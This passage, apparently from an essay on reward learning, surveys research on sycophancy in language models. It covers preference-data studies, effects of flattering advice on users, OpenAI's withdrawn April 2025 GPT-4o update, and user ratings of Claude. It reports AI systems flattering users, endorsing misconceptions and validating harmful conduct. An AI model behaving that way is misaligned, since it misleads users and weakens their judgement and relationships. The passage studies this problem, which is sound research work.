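Collecting new labels from the same raters on the trained policy's outputs would not have solved the problem, because those raters would have reported a clear improvement. The new labels would have to come from people with more time or better tools.

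### Agreement with the user in preference data

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistaken belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in Anthropic's public data on helpfulness. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used these features to predict which response people chose. Their predictions were 71.3% accurate on held-out pairs, about as accurate as a large reward model trained on the data.

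Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the features that best predicted which response won. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. But with everything else equal, no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of only 0.24 in Bradley-Terry reward.

The analysis doesn't distinguish agreement with a correct belief from agreement with a false one. To make this distinction in three datasets, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each response agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response agreed more strongly with the claim than the other response did, minus how often it agreed less strongly.

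| User's claim | Anthropic data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters modestly preferred agreement. The more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data and 52% in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims, where agreeing is correct. Rewarding agreement in those cases raises the correlation with the true reward, but a reward model may then learn to reward agreement in general.

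The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral and interpersonal claims. These voters judge replies to their own prompts, while Anthropic's crowdworkers only imagined having written the requests. People may be worse judges of a reply when it concerns their own conduct. However, the two responses in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different models, so the more agreeable model may also have been better in other ways.

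These datasets don't isolate a single base policy. Sharma and colleagues come closer by testing the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They sampled up to 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This made the responses less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. The reward model therefore seems to have penalised these two kinds of sycophancy, on average, in that policy's outputs. However, Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often as its reinforcement learning progressed. That training used a different starting model and different prompts, so more optimisation may not be the only reason the results differ.

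They also tested whether people prefer persuasive falsehoods to the truth. For 266 misconceptions, crowdworkers compared a helpful correction with a response that endorsed the misconception. They had no internet access and did not hold the belief themselves. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model scored the endorsement above the correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples under another reward model, so the result is better evidence about heavy optimisation than about ordinary outputs.

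### Sycophancy in the base policy

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that supervised models are already sycophantic before preference training. A rater's taste for flattery could therefore affect the correlation on these models' outputs. The researchers ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models after each stage of training. In every case, the supervised model's score was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the others.

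One test measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The supervised models did so in 51% to 61% of cases, so a sample of their responses would contain many examples of both giving in and keeping the correct answer. If raters favoured giving in, the learned reward would correlate less with the true reward on the base policy's outputs even before any optimisation, at least for prompts of this kind.

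The results don't show whether human raters have this bias. The preference training used direct methods such as DPO rather than a separate reward model, and GPT-4o labelled the comparisons in one of the three datasets. The results do weaken the common claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy.

### Ratings compared with a later outcome

Personal advice often has no correct answer to compare ratings with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, instead measured what people intended to do after receiving advice. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the community. In another, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or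 non-sycophantic chatbot.

| Effect of sycophantic replies | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Belief in being right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

If the true reward includes helping people repair relationships they have damaged, quality ratings favoured the wrong replies here. This probably affects ordinary outputs as well as heavily optimised ones. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 widely used models absolved the user in 51% of cases where the online community had blamed the user, so raters who judge such models will often see both replies that absolve the user and replies that don't.

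However, the experiments compared two deliberately different styles and did not measure the correlation within one model's responses. They also measured what participants intended to do rather than what they did. Nobody established who was at fault in participants' own conflicts, so being less willing to apologise was not necessarily a mistake.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training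 and the checks before release.

OpenAI already trained the model on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

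Offline test results before release looked good, including those for the model's behaviour, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

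A signal can look good on existing responses and still cause this kind of failure. OpenAI has published neither its signals nor their weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that among existing responses, the true reward $R$ and agreeableness $S$ are uncorrelated and each have variance 1.

| Reward signal | Formula | Correlation with $R$ | Effect of training on agreeableness |
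|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | $R-0.5S$ | 0.89 | Lowers it |
| User ratings | $R+S$ | 0.71 | Raises it |
| Average of both | $R+0.25S$ | 0.97 | Raises it |

Adding the user ratings raises the correlation from 0.89 to 0.97, so a developer who checked only existing responses would approve the change. But the combined signal rewards agreeableness, which the primary signal penalised. If agreeableness is harmless at its usual level but seriously harmful in excess, enough training on the combined signal will lower the true reward.

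OpenAI's accounts fit this explanation but don't establish it. The company published no correlation between user ratings and a more careful judgement of the same responses. User ratings may have tracked quality well until further training changed the model's responses, or they may have favoured excessive agreement from the start. Careful ratings of GPT-4o's responses from before the update could distinguish these possibilities.

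OpenAI also did not report results from removing only the user-rating signal, so how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy is unknown. The company said that memory can sometimes worsen sycophancy, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. In later tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inserting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

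The case gives clearer evidence about testing. The trial users judged the new policy's outputs, as a developer should want after optimisation, but their approval was still misleading. Wen and colleagues' raters similarly approved wrong answers and incorrect programs.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and treating behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. OpenAI said it would give much more weight in training to long-term user satisfaction, which a rating of a single response can't measure directly.

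### User ratings of Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar conflict in user ratings of Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or make important personal decisions for them. They used Claude to classify the conversations, and its severity ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. In feedback that users submitted from late 2024 to late 2025, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms received a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation.

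Users of a deployed model gave the ratings, so the finding concerns a policy that had already been through training, rather than an SFT model. Users also chose when to give feedback, so the rated conversations are a selected sample. Conversations that carried a risk of harm did not necessarily cause it, and the researchers note that some people may genuinely want to defer to an AI system.

In a separate random sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, the most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in only 0.076%. Errors on so few conversations would barely change a correlation over all of them, unless the harm in each was enormous. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all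 conversations. User ratings may therefore be least reliable in personal conversations, even if they work well overall.
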